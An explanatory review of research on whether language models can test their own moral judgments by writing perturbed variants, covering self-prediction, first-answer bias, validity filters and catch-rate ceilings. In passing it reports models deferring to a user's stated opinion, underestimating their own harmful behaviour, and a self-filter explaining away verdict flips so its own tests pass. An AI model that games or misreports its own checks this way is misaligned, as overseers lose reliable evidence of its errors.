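A generator that makes changes too small to flip a verdict is harder to detect, because its variants look fair and its results look good. Every input in the income task had some revision that would have flipped the answer, but when the models tried to write the smallest such revision, the answer stayed the same almost 64 percent of the time. Someone who saw only these attempts would conclude that the answers were hard to change. In a moral self-test, nobody knows whether a fair variant that flips the verdict exists, so a steady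 verdict could mean that the judge is consistent or that the generator failed to find a variant that would flip it.

Age and education are both relevant to income, so the study did not test whether models can find irrelevant features that sway them. The size of an edit also doesn't determine whether it is fair. A point-of-view rewrite can replace most of the words in a post without changing the events, while changing "he asked once" to "he asked all evening" replaces only one word but alters the case. A self-test needs a change that barely affects the morally relevant facts, even if it greatly alters everything else.

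Even so, the results are discouraging, because the income task has only two features, both stated in the prompt, and the models still did not reliably change them by the amount needed to change the verdict. Mayne and colleagues expect more features to make the problem harder. In a moral dilemma, the generator would also have to identify something like length or the order of events as a possible influence on the verdict.

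### Evidence that models can predict themselves

Other researchers have found better self-prediction, mostly after training. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict features of their answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character or whether they would choose the more wealth-seeking option. The models had to reply without writing out their reasoning first. Before training, they did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. After GPT-4o was trained on tens of thousands of examples of its own behaviour, its accuracy on new tasks rose from 32.6 to 49.4 percent.

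The researchers then trained a second model on the same facts about the first. Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8 percent of the time. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour raised its accuracy only to about 35 percent. GPT-4o also predicted itself more accurately than Llama predicted it. When the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further training, its self-predictions matched its new behaviour more often than its old behaviour, although it had not been trained to predict the new behaviour.

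Binder and colleagues take this as evidence of introspection, meaning knowledge that a model gets from its internal states and could not get from its training data. They suggest that a model might internally simulate its answer and then read off the property it was asked about. This would fit their finding that models could not predict properties of longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review. A model might be able to simulate a one-word verdict, but perhaps not one that follows several paragraphs of reasoning.

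Two later papers also support some form of self-knowledge. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Li, Guo and colleagues report that models trained to explain their own internal workings did so better than other models, even more capable ones. Models usually needed training to do this. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), Mayne, Kang and colleagues gave a model's explanation of its answer to other models, which used it to predict the first model's answers to altered inputs. The explanations helped them correct between 11.0 and 36.5 percent of the predictions they would otherwise have got wrong, and were more useful than explanations written by other models.

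Harry Mayne is the first author of both this paper and the one on decision boundaries, and their results are compatible. An explanation can correctly name a feature that mattered without indicating how far it would have to change to alter the verdict. Such an explanation is still useful for a self-test. If the judge's explanation for clearing the man in the tea dilemma is that he sounded concerned, the generator can at least vary how concerned he sounds.

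Researchers disagree about how much of this is introspection. Lindsey, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), cites a finding that models predict other models better the more similar they are, but gain no further advantage when predicting themselves. Lindsey accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict others and attributes this to access to their own learned concepts, but does not think it shows that they are aware of their own processing. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) argues that a model with real access to its own states should outperform another model given the same information. In October 2026, the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) described the results on such access as mixed.

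A correct prediction of where a judge's verdicts would change helps target a test, whatever the prediction is based on. But if it is based only on general knowledge of how language models behave, the judge has no special advantage in writing its own test.

### Predicting the effect of a particular edit

The most relevant self-prediction here is whether a given change to the prompt would change the model's answer. The evidence that a model can predict itself better than another model can is weakest for this kind of prediction. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict whether a hint, or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?", would make them switch answers. Llama 70B was right about itself 74.5 percent of the time, well above the 50 percent baseline, but GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5 percent of the time.

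In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked 18 models nine kinds of question about their own behaviour, including whether an edit would change their answer and what edit would. In one failure chosen as an illustration, the researchers inserted a short misleading statement into a simple maths problem. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both predicted that the edit would make no difference, but GPT-5.5 changed its answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten attempts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten. Across the benchmark, models showed some skill but were far from perfect, and several of the strongest did worse than smaller ones at predicting whether an edit would change their answer.

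Raw accuracy can be misleading. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, surface edits flipped 7.5 percent of verdicts, so a model that always predicted "no change" would be right 92.5 percent of the time but useless for choosing edits. Zeng and colleagues therefore scored each model by its improvement over a rule that ignores the particular example. Training raised this score in three families of open-weight models, but a model trained to predict its own behavior did not consistently do better than a different model trained to predict that behavior.

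In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on moral verdicts. They used older posts from "Am I the Asshole?" and added the user's opinion, such as "I'm pretty sure the poster is not the asshole." Each model gave a verdict that agreed with the opinion, then answered whether removing the opinion would have changed that verdict. Removing it would have changed the verdict in half the cases.

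Without training, neither model could tell these cases apart. Qwen3-8B answered that its verdict would change in practically every case, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B answered that it never would. After training on the measured effects of thousands of other edits, Qwen3-8B recognised 82 percent of the cases where the opinion had changed its verdict and gave a false alarm in 9 percent of the others. The larger model recognised only 11 percent, with no false alarms. Claude Opus 4.8, given the same conversations, recognised 67 percent of the smaller model's cases and 32 percent of the larger model's.

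The smaller model's improvement is impressive because the training data contained nothing aimed at this task. But other models also seem able to predict a model's behaviour. When Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on identical data about one of them, the other predicted that model's behaviour as well as the model predicted its own.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested broader predictions by asking twelve models, including versions of GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, how often they would, for example, abandon a correct answer when a user objected. Even when the models were shown the exact test questions, the correlation between their predictions and their behaviour was only 0.24. It was 0.28 when they were asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves. Frontier models were not detectably better than smaller ones at predicting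 their own behaviour, though the study could not rule out a modest improvement.

Given only a description of a situation, the models also estimated their own rate of harmful behaviour at 15 percentage points lower than the rate for AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar measured tendencies across many situations, and predicting how one edit would affect one verdict is a different task. Still, if the pattern carries over, a model asked what might sway its moral verdicts would mostly list things that sway AI systems in general, and might underestimate how much they affect its own verdicts.

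### Finding the boundary by trial

A self-test doesn't need these predictions, because the judge can simply answer the variant. Binder and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues both point out that anyone able to run a model can find out what an edit does by trying it. In the two-feature example, the judge has already cleared the man at 1,000 words. The generator then tries 200 words, and the judge blames him. The judge clears him at 600 words and blames him again at 400. These three trials show that the boundary must lie between 400 and 600 words, without requiring the model to have any knowledge of itself.

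*iFlip* (2026) describes a version of this search for ordinary text. A language model edits a passage to change the label a classifier gives it. The classifier labels the edited passage, and the model receives the label and confidence score and tries again. Once the label flips, the model gets a new instruction to bring the text as close to the original as it can without losing the flip. The confidence score helps because a drop in it suggests that an edit came closer to flipping the label, even if the label stayed the same.

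Zeng and colleagues needed a similar loop to make their training data, because their edit-writing model often could not find another model's boundary on the first attempt. They returned failed edits for revision until one worked or they gave up on the example. Karvonen and colleagues had an investigator model study each surprising behaviour by making several edits and sampling repeated answers to each. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed two parameters. Many other edits that the investigators chose to try had almost no effect.

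The researchers also had Qwen3.5-397B investigate itself, which is close to a self-generated test. It completed successful investigations. They measured the effect of every edit directly, so a wrong guess wasted a trial but did not corrupt the result.

Repeated trials can also show which cases to start from. Llama's income answers varied only near its boundary, so a judge that gives different verdicts when the same question is repeated is probably close to a boundary on that case. A generator could concentrate its edits on such cases. This would produce more flips, but it would steer the test away from errors the judge makes every time.

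Searching for flips makes it more important to filter the variants and repeat the results. The easiest way to flip a verdict is to change the facts, so a generator that keeps revising until something flips will tend to produce unfair variants unless the filter removes them. *iFlip*'s instruction to stay close to the original limits the size of the edit, but a small edit can still change who did what. A long search also turns up more chance flips, so the tester has to repeat a variant that flips the verdict before counting it.

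Trial and error can show how far to change a case in a direction the generator has already proposed, but it doesn't widen the range of directions, and more attempts from the same generator may add little. Developers can also train a generator on the results of its trials, so that it learns which directions tend to work. Without this training, the generator is limited to the directions the model happens to come up with when it reads the case.

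## How a model's own reading and first answer shape the tests it writes

The variations a model writes to test its own judgment depend on how it has read the case. The model has usually also given a verdict before it writes them, and it may later decide which of them were fair. At each of these steps, its view of the case can influence the test that is supposed to check that view.

In the tea dilemma, the man tries to nudge his girlfriend to change her mind, which could mean one light suggestion or several minutes of pressure. Suppose the model judging the post assumes it was a light suggestion and clears him. When the same model rewords the post, it writes "I gently suggested something else" in one variant and "I wondered aloud whether a herbal tea might be better" in another. Both variants state the model's guess as fact. The model clears the man every time, so the results don't show that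 its first verdict depended on a guess.

### Rewording a question can settle what it means

*Detect Before You Disambiguate* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model tends to choose one meaning whenever it rephrases something ambiguous, because it has to choose a meaning to understand the text. For example, "When did the team win the championship?" leaves open which team and which championship. A common way to detect such questions is to have a model rephrase them several times and see whether the answers disagree. If every rephrasing refers to the same team and championship, the answers agree and the question looks clear.

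The proposed alternative makes small edits that don't depend on any model's reading of the question. One rule swaps a word for a dictionary synonym, another expands "who's" to "who is", and another puts "Quick question" at the front. The system pools the answers to the original question and all its edited versions, then gives the question a score that rises as the answers split into more distinct groups.

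Chen and colleagues measure success by *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen ambiguous question gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clear one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

The experiments used questions about photographs and a model with 3 billion parameters. One version of the method, which edits only the words that most affect the model's answer, scored 0.708. When paraphrases written by a model replaced the edits, the score fell to 0.637, slightly below the 0.644 from repeating the unedited question. Answers to ambiguous questions also agreed more across the paraphrases than across plain repetitions. A self-test with the same problem could show fewer flips when a question is reworded than when it is repeated unchanged, which would look like excellent consistency.

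The researchers then gave a model the fixed rules as instructions, to see whether strict rules would stop its own reading from affecting the edits. The model did worse than ordinary software following the same rules in all four settings. On two sets of text questions, AUROC fell from 0.615 with the software to 0.598 with the model, and from 0.630 to 0.617. On two sets of image questions, it fell from 0.755 to 0.715 and from 0.563 to 0.538.

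These gaps are modest. The models had only 3 or 4 billion parameters, one set contained just 200 questions, and the paper gives no margins of error for the comparison. Even if the two methods were equally good, software would do better in all four settings by chance about one time in 16. Larger models may also be better at keeping a vague phrase vague when told to. The argument is plausible, but there is little evidence that it matters much in practice.

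Rule-based edits detected ambiguity less well than simple repetition for two of the three models tested when the questions came with a long Wikipedia passage. Chen and colleagues suggest that a long passage gives the model enough context to commit to one reading however the question is edited. A Reddit post might have the same effect, since it also supplies plenty of context.

Rule-based edits also can't reveal a reading that the judge adopts every time. With a larger model, Gemma-3-27B, the method missed 164 of 540 ambiguous image questions. In 154 of those, it was unclear what the question referred to, and in 69 the model gave at most two different answers across all the edits, apparently because it kept choosing the most obvious object. A judge that always takes "nudge" to mean a light suggestion will do so even after a rule changes the words around it.

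Simply asking the model to look for ambiguity may not help much. When Chen and colleagues asked their three models directly whether each question was ambiguous, the average scores were between 0.49 and 0.58, close to what guessing would give.

### Tests written after the answer

The effect of a first answer is easier to measure in programming, where researchers can check a model's work against a correct program. A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. If a model misunderstands a task, it may put the same mistake into both the program and the expected output, and the test will pass.

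Suppose the task is to count the people in a list who are 18 or older, and the model's program counts only those older than 18. A test with a list of one 18-year-old and an expected output of 1 exposes the fault, because the program returns 0. But if the model has just looked at its own program, it may write 0 as the expected output, and the faulty program passes.

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how often this happens. They had five models write ten programs for each of a large set of tasks, and kept the programs that ran normally but gave wrong outputs. They then removed programs that failed more than half of the tests supplied with the task, because those faults were easy to find. If several faulty programs remained for a task, they kept the one that failed the fewest tests. The catch rates therefore apply to subtle faults,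 and would probably have been higher if the obvious ones had been included.

A test caught a fault if the faulty program failed it and a correct program passed it. Tests the models wrote from the task description alone caught about 25 percent of faults, while tests they wrote later in the same conversation as the faulty program caught about 14 percent.

The table shows how many percentage points fewer faults each model caught under five other methods than it did from the description alone. In the first four methods, the model saw the program in a new conversation.

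| Model | Saw the program | Summarised the program first | Reasoned step by step first | Questioned its own tests afterwards | Same conversation as the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 11.4 | 9.8 | 7.6 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 15.2 | 17.5 | 14.1 | 16.0 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 18.2 | 20.7 | 25.8 | 16.7 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 12.9 | 15.3 | 12.9 | 15.3 | 13.6 |
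| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.7 | 12.8 | 9.5 | 11.3 | 7.9 |

All 25 differences were statistically significant. The 25.8 for GPT-4.1 mini may be a misprint, because the paper's reported average for step-by-step reasoning is a point lower than the average of the five figures in that column.

Starting a new conversation didn't help if it contained the program, and neither extra reasoning nor extra tests removed the problem. When Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned its own tests, it ended up with 7,789 of them, but they caught fewer faults than the 4,374 it wrote from the description alone. The models also made little use of the description once they could see the program. Adding the description raised the catch rate by only 1.9 points on average.

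Konstantinou and colleagues also counted how often the tests *triggered* a fault, meaning they used an input on which the faulty and correct programs behaved differently. A test can trigger a fault without catching it if its expected output is wrong. Tests written from the description alone caught the most faults, yet they often triggered the fewest. Seeing the program evidently didn't stop the models from choosing inputs that trigger faults. More likely, it led them to write the wrong expected outputs, although the researchers didn't check those outputs directly.

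A moral self-test by perturbation needs no expected output, because it only compares two verdicts. The drop from 25 to 14 percent may therefore overstate how much a first verdict harms the writing of variants. The closest equivalent to an expected output is the validity filter's decision that a variant *should* leave the verdict unchanged. If this comparison holds, a first verdict would do most of its harm during filtering.

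An earlier answer can influence what a model writes next. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave models wrong solutions to a problem and told them to check these before writing their own. In a puzzle where the player combines four numbers to make 24, the new attempts resembled the wrong solutions more closely than attempts made without them. Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not remove the effect. The wrong solutions came from a few open-weight models, so a model could be influenced by a solution it had not written.

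By analogy, a generator that has just explained that the man acted out of concern might keep writing variants about how concerned he was. But the effect was much weaker in the strongest models. On four sets of competition maths problems, one wrong solution lowered the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model, by 27 to 38 percentage points. The change in GPT-5's accuracy ranged from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 1.

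### Refusals and familiar prose

Sometimes the generator refuses to write any variants. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini for five paraphrases of every question in a large collection of multiple-choice benchmarks. It refused on 31 questions, typically because they contained explicit language or other content its safety training had taught it to avoid. The paper's text gives the total as 53,966 questions and its table gives 52,966. Refusals were rare, at about 0.06 percent of either total, though the text gives a much lower figure of "less than 0.0004%".

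The researchers left those questions out, which could hardly have affected their averages. But most of their questions came from sources such as science tests and school reading exams. Moral dilemmas are more likely to involve violence, sex or abuse, so a generator might refuse them more often. Those refusals would fall mostly on some of the cases where bad advice could do the most harm. Reporting only the flip rate would hide this gap, so a self-test should also list the cases for which the generator wrote nothing.

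When the generator writes a variant, the judge reads a post in its own prose style. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that GPT-4 can recognise its own text and that models give higher ratings to text they find predictable, as their own tends to be. In the paper's experiments, models often judged the same output more favourably when it appeared as their own earlier reply, but simply telling them who had written it made little difference.

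This evidence suggests two ways familiarity could distort a self-test, though it doesn't show that a judge is more lenient toward a narrator whose post it has rewritten. First, the judge might change its verdict because the rewrite replaced a stranger's slang and typos with the judge's own smooth prose, and the tester would wrongly attribute the new verdict to the intended change. Second, the filter might accept an unfaithful variant because it reads well. To separate style from content, a tester can compare two rewrites by the same model with each other instead of with the original post.

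### Explaining a flip away

Suppose the judge has cleared the man, and the generator moves the girlfriend's complaint to the start of the post without changing any sentence. The judge now blames him. The same model, acting as the filter, then decides whether the two versions are morally equivalent. It answers that they are not, because the second version puts her distress at the centre and so describes a man who cared less about it. The test discards the variant and records no flip.

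That defence is wrong because both versions contain the same sentences about the man, so he can't have cared less in one than in the other. The new order changed the judge's response, and the filter treated that response as a fact about him.

In another variant, the generator replaces "tried to nudge her" with "tried to talk her out of it". The judge blames him again, and the filter flags the variant because talking someone out of something takes more pressure than nudging them. This time the objection is right, because how hard he pressed her is central to whether he did anything wrong. Counting the changed verdict as a flip would be a false alarm.

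A good defence identifies a fact that appears in only one version and explains why that fact affects who is to blame. Checking that the fact differs between versions is fairly easy, because someone can look for the words that state or imply it. Deciding whether it affects blame is a moral judgment, and the judge may make the same mistake there as in its verdict. If the judge gives far too much weight to a narrator's tone, it will also treat a change of tone as morally relevant, and the filter will throw out the variants that could have exposed the mistake.

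Some variants fill in a detail the original left open. Suppose the post doesn't make clear how many times the man asked, and the judge clears him in a variant where he asks once but blames him in one where he asks five times. The two verdicts show that the judge's answer to the original depended on a detail it didn't have, and perhaps it should have said so. They don't contradict each other, since the facts differ. A filter that can only accept or reject variants would discard this useful result, so it needs a third option for variants that settle an open question.

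The filter can't accept everything, because models write a lot of bad tests. In *Consistency Meets Verification*, Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues (2026) had three models write software tests from task descriptions. When the models wrote each test in a single step, only 35 to 70 percent of the tests were valid, meaning that a correct program passed them. Of 100 invalid tests that the researchers examined, 28 checked for behavior that wasn't in the task description. In a test of moral judgment, the equivalent would be a variant in which the generator gives the man a motive that the post doesn't mention.

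Their system filters the tests without access to a correct program. The model writes several programs for the same task and runs every test on all of them. The system groups together programs that pass exactly the same tests, and gives each group a score:

score = tests passed × √(number of programs in the group)

It then takes a program from the highest-scoring group as its reference and discards every test that the program fails. Of the remaining tests, 84 to 91 percent were valid, and the filter kept 89 to 96 percent of the original valid tests.

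Those are good results, but the valid tests that the filter discards could be the most useful ones. If the reference program contains a fault, it will fail every valid test that exposes the fault, so the filter will discard those tests and keep the ones that miss it. When Taherkhani and colleagues replaced the carefully checked programs with first drafts, the filter discarded more valid tests. A judge that uses its first verdict as the reference has the same problem, because if that verdict is wrong, every variant that reveals the mistake will look unfair.

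The judges' answers can't show that the variants are fair either. Lunardi and colleagues have not yet checked their paraphrases by hand. Part of their evidence that the paraphrases kept the original meaning is that models gave more distinct answers to a question as more paraphrases of it were added. But the number of distinct answers can never fall when a paraphrase is added, so faulty paraphrases would have produced the same pattern.

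### Keeping the first answer out of the test

One remedy is to filter out unfair variants before anyone knows how the judge will rule on them. Suppose a judge tests itself on 200 variants and changes its verdict on 40. A filter model that is given the verdicts rejects 30 of those 40 and 16 of the other 160, which leaves 10 flips among 154 variants, or 6.5 percent. The same model then filters the 200 variants again in new conversations, given only the original and the variant. It rejects 12 of the 40 and the same 16 of the others, which leaves 28 flips among 172 variants, or 16 percent.

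Both filters reject a larger share of the variants that changed the verdict. This can happen without bias, because a variant that alters the facts is more likely to change the verdict. The 18 variants that the model rejected only when it could see the verdicts are more suspicious. Some of the difference between the two rounds of filtering may be noise, so the tester should repeat both rounds and have someone read those 18 variants. Another model could do the filtering without seeing the verdicts, but the two models might still share a mistaken view of what is morally relevant.

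Some direct evidence indicates that a fresh context helps a model notice mistakes. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed identical errors either in a user's message or in a model's own reply, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. For example, a model that recovered from 80 of 100 errors in the user's message but only 28 in its own reply would have a blind spot of 1 − 28/80, or 65 percent. The average across 14 open-weight models, none of them trained for long reasoning, was 64.5 percent. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89 percent on average, so the models could often correct their own replies but usually didn't start to without a prompt.

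The benefit was much smaller for errors the models had made naturally. When Tsui presented these as someone else's work, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them. The models may have lacked the information needed to catch the rest. A judge with a mistaken moral view would presumably have the same difficulty, because the same view would carry over into a new conversation.

A small experiment by Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, also gives only limited support for reviewing work in a fresh context. Song planted 150 errors in 30 programs, documents and scripts, then had Claude Opus 4.6 review them. It found 27 percent of the errors in a new conversation that contained only the finished work, and 28 percent in a single review within the original conversation. A second review in the original conversation found 23 percent and raised more false alarms. On a measure that counts both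 errors found and false alarms, the new conversation did reliably better than the second review, but not reliably better than the single review. The clearest practical lesson is to avoid asking for a second review in the same conversation.

Konstantinou and colleagues' results are stronger evidence for leaving out the earlier answer. Their models caught fewer faults whenever they could see the faulty program, even in a new conversation. For a moral self-test, this suggests giving the generator the original post without the judge's verdict or explanation, or having it write the variants before the judge rules. Taherkhani and colleagues found that separating the steps also helped. When their models wrote a scenario for each test first and added the expected output later, the share of valid tests rose by 4 to 10 percentage points, and the tests ran more of each program's code.

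One drawback of hiding the verdict is that the generator also loses the judge's explanation, which can suggest what to vary. Similarly, in the programming study, tests written without access to the program often triggered fewer faults. A tester could get the benefits of both approaches by collecting one batch of variants before the verdict and another after it, then checking both with the same blind filter.

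The generator still chooses a reading of the post even if it starts in a new conversation or can't see the verdict. Ordinary software following fixed rules can avoid this. It can rename the answer options, move the instructions or reverse the question without interpreting the post, and changes like these can flip many verdicts.

Rules that edit the story itself are riskier. One of Chen and colleagues' examples turns "Who won the game?" into "Who prevailed the game?", which is merely clumsy. But a rule that replaced "nudge" with "push" would change how much pressure the man applied, so such edits still need a validity filter. No simple rule can retell the quarrel from the girlfriend's side, because whoever writes that version has to understand the story and therefore decide how to interpret the nudge.

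## Why more variants from the same generator stop finding errors

A generator that settles on one reading of a dilemma can still easily write hundreds of variants of it. If each new variant has a fresh chance of revealing a particular error in the judge, a large enough batch is very likely to reveal it. But some errors may have no chance of showing up in anything this generator writes, so a larger batch won't reveal them.

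### The ceiling on the catch rate

Let qⱼ be the chance that a single variant exposes flawed verdict j. For that to happen, the generator has to write a suitable variant, the validity filter has to accept it, and the judge has to change its verdict. Suppose the generator tells the tea dilemma from the girlfriend's side in 20 percent of its variants, the filter accepts half of these, and the judge changes its verdict every time it receives one. Then qⱼ = 0.2 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.1. But qⱼ is zero if the generator never writes suitable variants, the filter always rejects them, or the error is stable and the judge never changes its verdict.

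One variant misses the flaw with probability 1 − qⱼ, and n independent variants all miss it with probability (1 − qⱼ)ⁿ. The expected catch rate is the average chance, over all J flaws, that at least one variant succeeds:

catch rate = (1/J) × Σ [1 − (1 − qⱼ)ⁿ]

As n grows, every term with qⱼ > 0 approaches 1, while terms with qⱼ = 0 stay at 0. The catch rate therefore approaches, but never exceeds, the share of flaws that this generator can expose.

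Suppose 60 percent of the judge's flaws have q = 0.1 and the other 40 percent have q = 0, which makes the average 0.06. The table compares this judge with one whose flaws all have q = 0.06.

| Variants of each case | Catch rate, 60% of flaws at 0.1 and 40% at 0 | Catch rate, all flaws at 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 5 | 24.6% | 26.6% |
| 10 | 39.1% | 46.1% |
| 20 | 52.7% | 71.0% |
| 50 | 59.7% | 95.5% |
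| 100 | 60.0% | 99.8% |

After five variants, the two judges are hard to tell apart. After 50, the variants miss 40 percent of flaws in the mixed case. A tester who knew only that a single variant exposes 6 percent of flaws might assume that every flaw has the same chance of being exposed, and expect 50 variants to miss fewer than 5 percent. With more than one variant, unequal chances always give a lower catch rate than equal chances with the same average, because many of the extra variants expose flaws that earlier ones have already exposed.

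A chance of exactly zero may be rare, since a language model can in principle write almost any text. In *NOVA*, Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026) use the same sum in a mathematical theory of how AI systems discover new knowledge by generating candidates and checking them. They prove that a system never finds anything outside the range it can generate, unless something widens that range. For language models, they say, the relevant range is what the model has a non-negligible chance of writing within its budget. A flaw with q = 0.0001 can be found, but 50 variants would expose it only 0.5 percent of the time, and an even chance would take about 6,900 variants.

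They also calculate what happens when the probabilities of discoveries decline gradually. If the kth most likely discovery has a probability proportional to 1/k^α, with α above 1, the number of attempts needed to make D different discoveries is proportional to D^α. With α = 2, finding twice as many errors takes four times as many variants. Such a self-test would never stop finding errors, but each new error would take more variants to find than the last. This result is theoretical, and nobody has measured α for a moral self-test.

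False alarms run out more slowly than exposable errors, a problem Avestimehr and colleagues call the contamination trap. Suppose a judge has ruled on 1,000 dilemmas and got 200 wrong, and the generator can expose 120 of those errors, each with q = 0.1. Suppose too that each variant of a correctly judged dilemma has a 1 percent chance of causing a false alarm, either because an unfair variant gets past the filter or because the judge gives a stray answer. The first ten variants of each dilemma expose about 78 errors and raise false alarms on about 76 sound verdicts. Variants 41 to 50 expose about one more error and raise false alarms on about 51 more sound verdicts.

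### Tests that repeat each other

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, give another way to estimate the ceiling. They study software tests written by language models, where tests from one source tend to catch the same faults. If ρ is the average correlation between tests, they treat n tests as equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number of tests = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

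The equivalent number of independent tests never exceeds 1/ρ, however large n becomes. If a single test catches a fault with average probability p, the detection rate levels off at about 1 − (1 − p)^(1/ρ). With p and ρ both at 0.1, a thousand tests are equivalent to about ten independent ones, and the detection rate levels off at 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent.

This is only a rule of thumb. The formula for the effective number comes from survey sampling, where it corrects the margin of error when respondents resemble one another. A detection rate depends on the chance that every test misses the fault, and the average correlation doesn't determine that chance. Ma and colleagues also use averages in place of the tests' varying strengths and the correlations between them, and call the result an approximating model.

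In the 60/40 example, the formula gives a ceiling of about 77 percent, well above the true ceiling of 60 percent. If one variant exposes a flaw, that flaw must be among the reachable 60 percent, so the next variant exposes it with probability 0.1 instead of 0.06. The correlation used in the formula is therefore (0.1 − 0.06)/(1 − 0.06), or about 0.043.

The formula can also be too pessimistic. If half the flaws have q = 0.2 and the other half have q = 0.01, it gives a ceiling of about 68 percent. But every flaw is reachable in this case, and 500 variants would catch 99.7 percent of them. The formula helps explain why repetitive tests lose their value, but it isn't a reliable way to calculate how many errors remain.

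### Evidence from programming contests

Ma and colleagues collected 1,840 recent problems from three programming contest sites, with an average of about 37 wrong human submissions per problem. Because they knew these programs were wrong, they could count how many a set of tests rejected.

In one experiment, a model supplied random inputs and a correct program supplied the expected outputs. Detection rose quickly as tests were added, then levelled off below 100 percent. On problems from the site AtCoder, 100 tests rejected 82.85 percent of the wrong programs, but they rejected every wrong program for only 21.89 percent of the problems.

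The levelling off is consistent with a ceiling but doesn't prove that one exists. A curve also flattens when the remaining faults are merely rare, as in the example with q = 0.01. The experiment used random inputs, so it doesn't measure how quickly a model runs out of new tests when it designs them itself.

In another experiment, closer to a self-test, three open-weight models each wrote 50 complete tests per problem, including expected outputs. Many of the tests were invalid, and those that survived a check against a correct program often rejected fewer than 60 percent of the wrong submissions. The models' own solutions passed these tests easily. On older AtCoder problems, for which the official tests are public, they did much better on the models' tests than on the official ones.

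Part of that weakness arises because the models often got the expected outputs wrong. A moral self-test has no expected outputs, so it may be less affected.

Ma and colleagues also plotted the patterns of errors in programs written by models and by people. The models' errors clustered tightly, while the human errors spread widely. Tests built mainly from model-written material missed faults in human programs much more often than faults in model programs. The plot compresses many dimensions into a few, which can hide variety, but the difference in missed faults doesn't depend on the plot.

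The researchers then used their method, SAGA, in which a model studies ten correct human solutions to each problem, along with wrong programs and the corrected versions the same contestants submitted later. The model uses these to write scripts that produce test inputs. On the AtCoder problems, 50 SAGA tests rejected 93.81 percent of the wrong programs, compared with 82.85 percent for 100 random tests. The SAGA tests rejected every wrong program on 41.33 percent of the problems, compared with 21.89 percent for the random tests.

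On a newer set of 270 problems, the researchers compared different kinds of human material, with 50 tests per problem.

| Source of the tests | Wrong programs rejected | Problems with every wrong program rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Random inputs | 81.07% | 16.72% |
| SAGA, correct solutions only | 88.00% | 26.05% |
| SAGA, corrected mistakes only | 88.16% | 26.67% |
| SAGA, both | 90.62% | 32.58% |

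On problems from another site, Codeforces, Ma and colleagues left out the mistakes and doubled the number of correct solutions, but the extra solutions didn't make up for the missing mistakes. The share of wrong programs rejected fell from 90.89 to 88.09 percent, and the share of problems with every wrong program rejected fell from 47.08 to 38.73 percent.

Ma and colleagues don't state whether they kept the wrong submissions that SAGA studied separate from the ones used to score its tests. If the two sets overlapped, part of the gain came from studying the same faults its tests then had to find. This is less of a concern for the version that relied on correct solutions, which still gained about seven percentage points over random inputs.

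### What a model's own disagreements reveal

Other results are much more favourable to testing without outside help. In *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026) had each of 16 models write ten programs per task for 590 short Python tasks. They ran the programs on 1,000 inputs per task and looked for disagreements between programs by the same model.

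As with a flip, two programs that give different outputs for the same input can't both be right. Valentin and colleagues define *incoherence* as the chance that two of a model's programs disagree on a random input. They prove that it is at most twice the chance that a single program gives the wrong output.

Without an answer key, this method detected 69 percent of the tasks with errors on the MBPP benchmark and 66 percent on HumanEval. It cannot raise a false alarm if each input has only one correct output. Ranking the 16 models by how often each model's own answers disagreed gave nearly the same order as ranking them by their actual errors, with rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.94.

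Taking more samples soon became poor value. The table shows the results for GPT-4o.

| Programs per task | Error tasks detected, MBPP | Error tasks detected, HumanEval | Cost on MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.7% | 33.3% | $1.76 |
| 5 | 63.6% | 58.5% | $4.40 |
| 10 | 72.4% | 70.4% | $8.81 |
| 25 | 77.4% | 82.7% | $22.03 |
| 50 | 81.1% | 81.8% | $43.95 |

Increasing the number of programs fivefold, from 10 to 50, added 8.6 percentage points on MBPP and 11.4 on HumanEval. The paper's introduction gives the gain as eight points. These percentages slightly obscure the progress, because a larger sample can also reveal errors on tasks where the first ten programs had none, which increases the number of tasks to be detected.

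Making the samples more varied worked about as well as taking more of them. Valentin and colleagues raised GPT-4o's *temperature*, a setting that makes a model's output more random, from 0.2 to 1.0. With ten programs per task, detection on MBPP rose from 54 to 81 percent, about the same as with 50 programs at the default temperature of 0.6. The cost barely changed. Some of the improvement may have come from easily detected careless mistakes that the extra randomness introduced.

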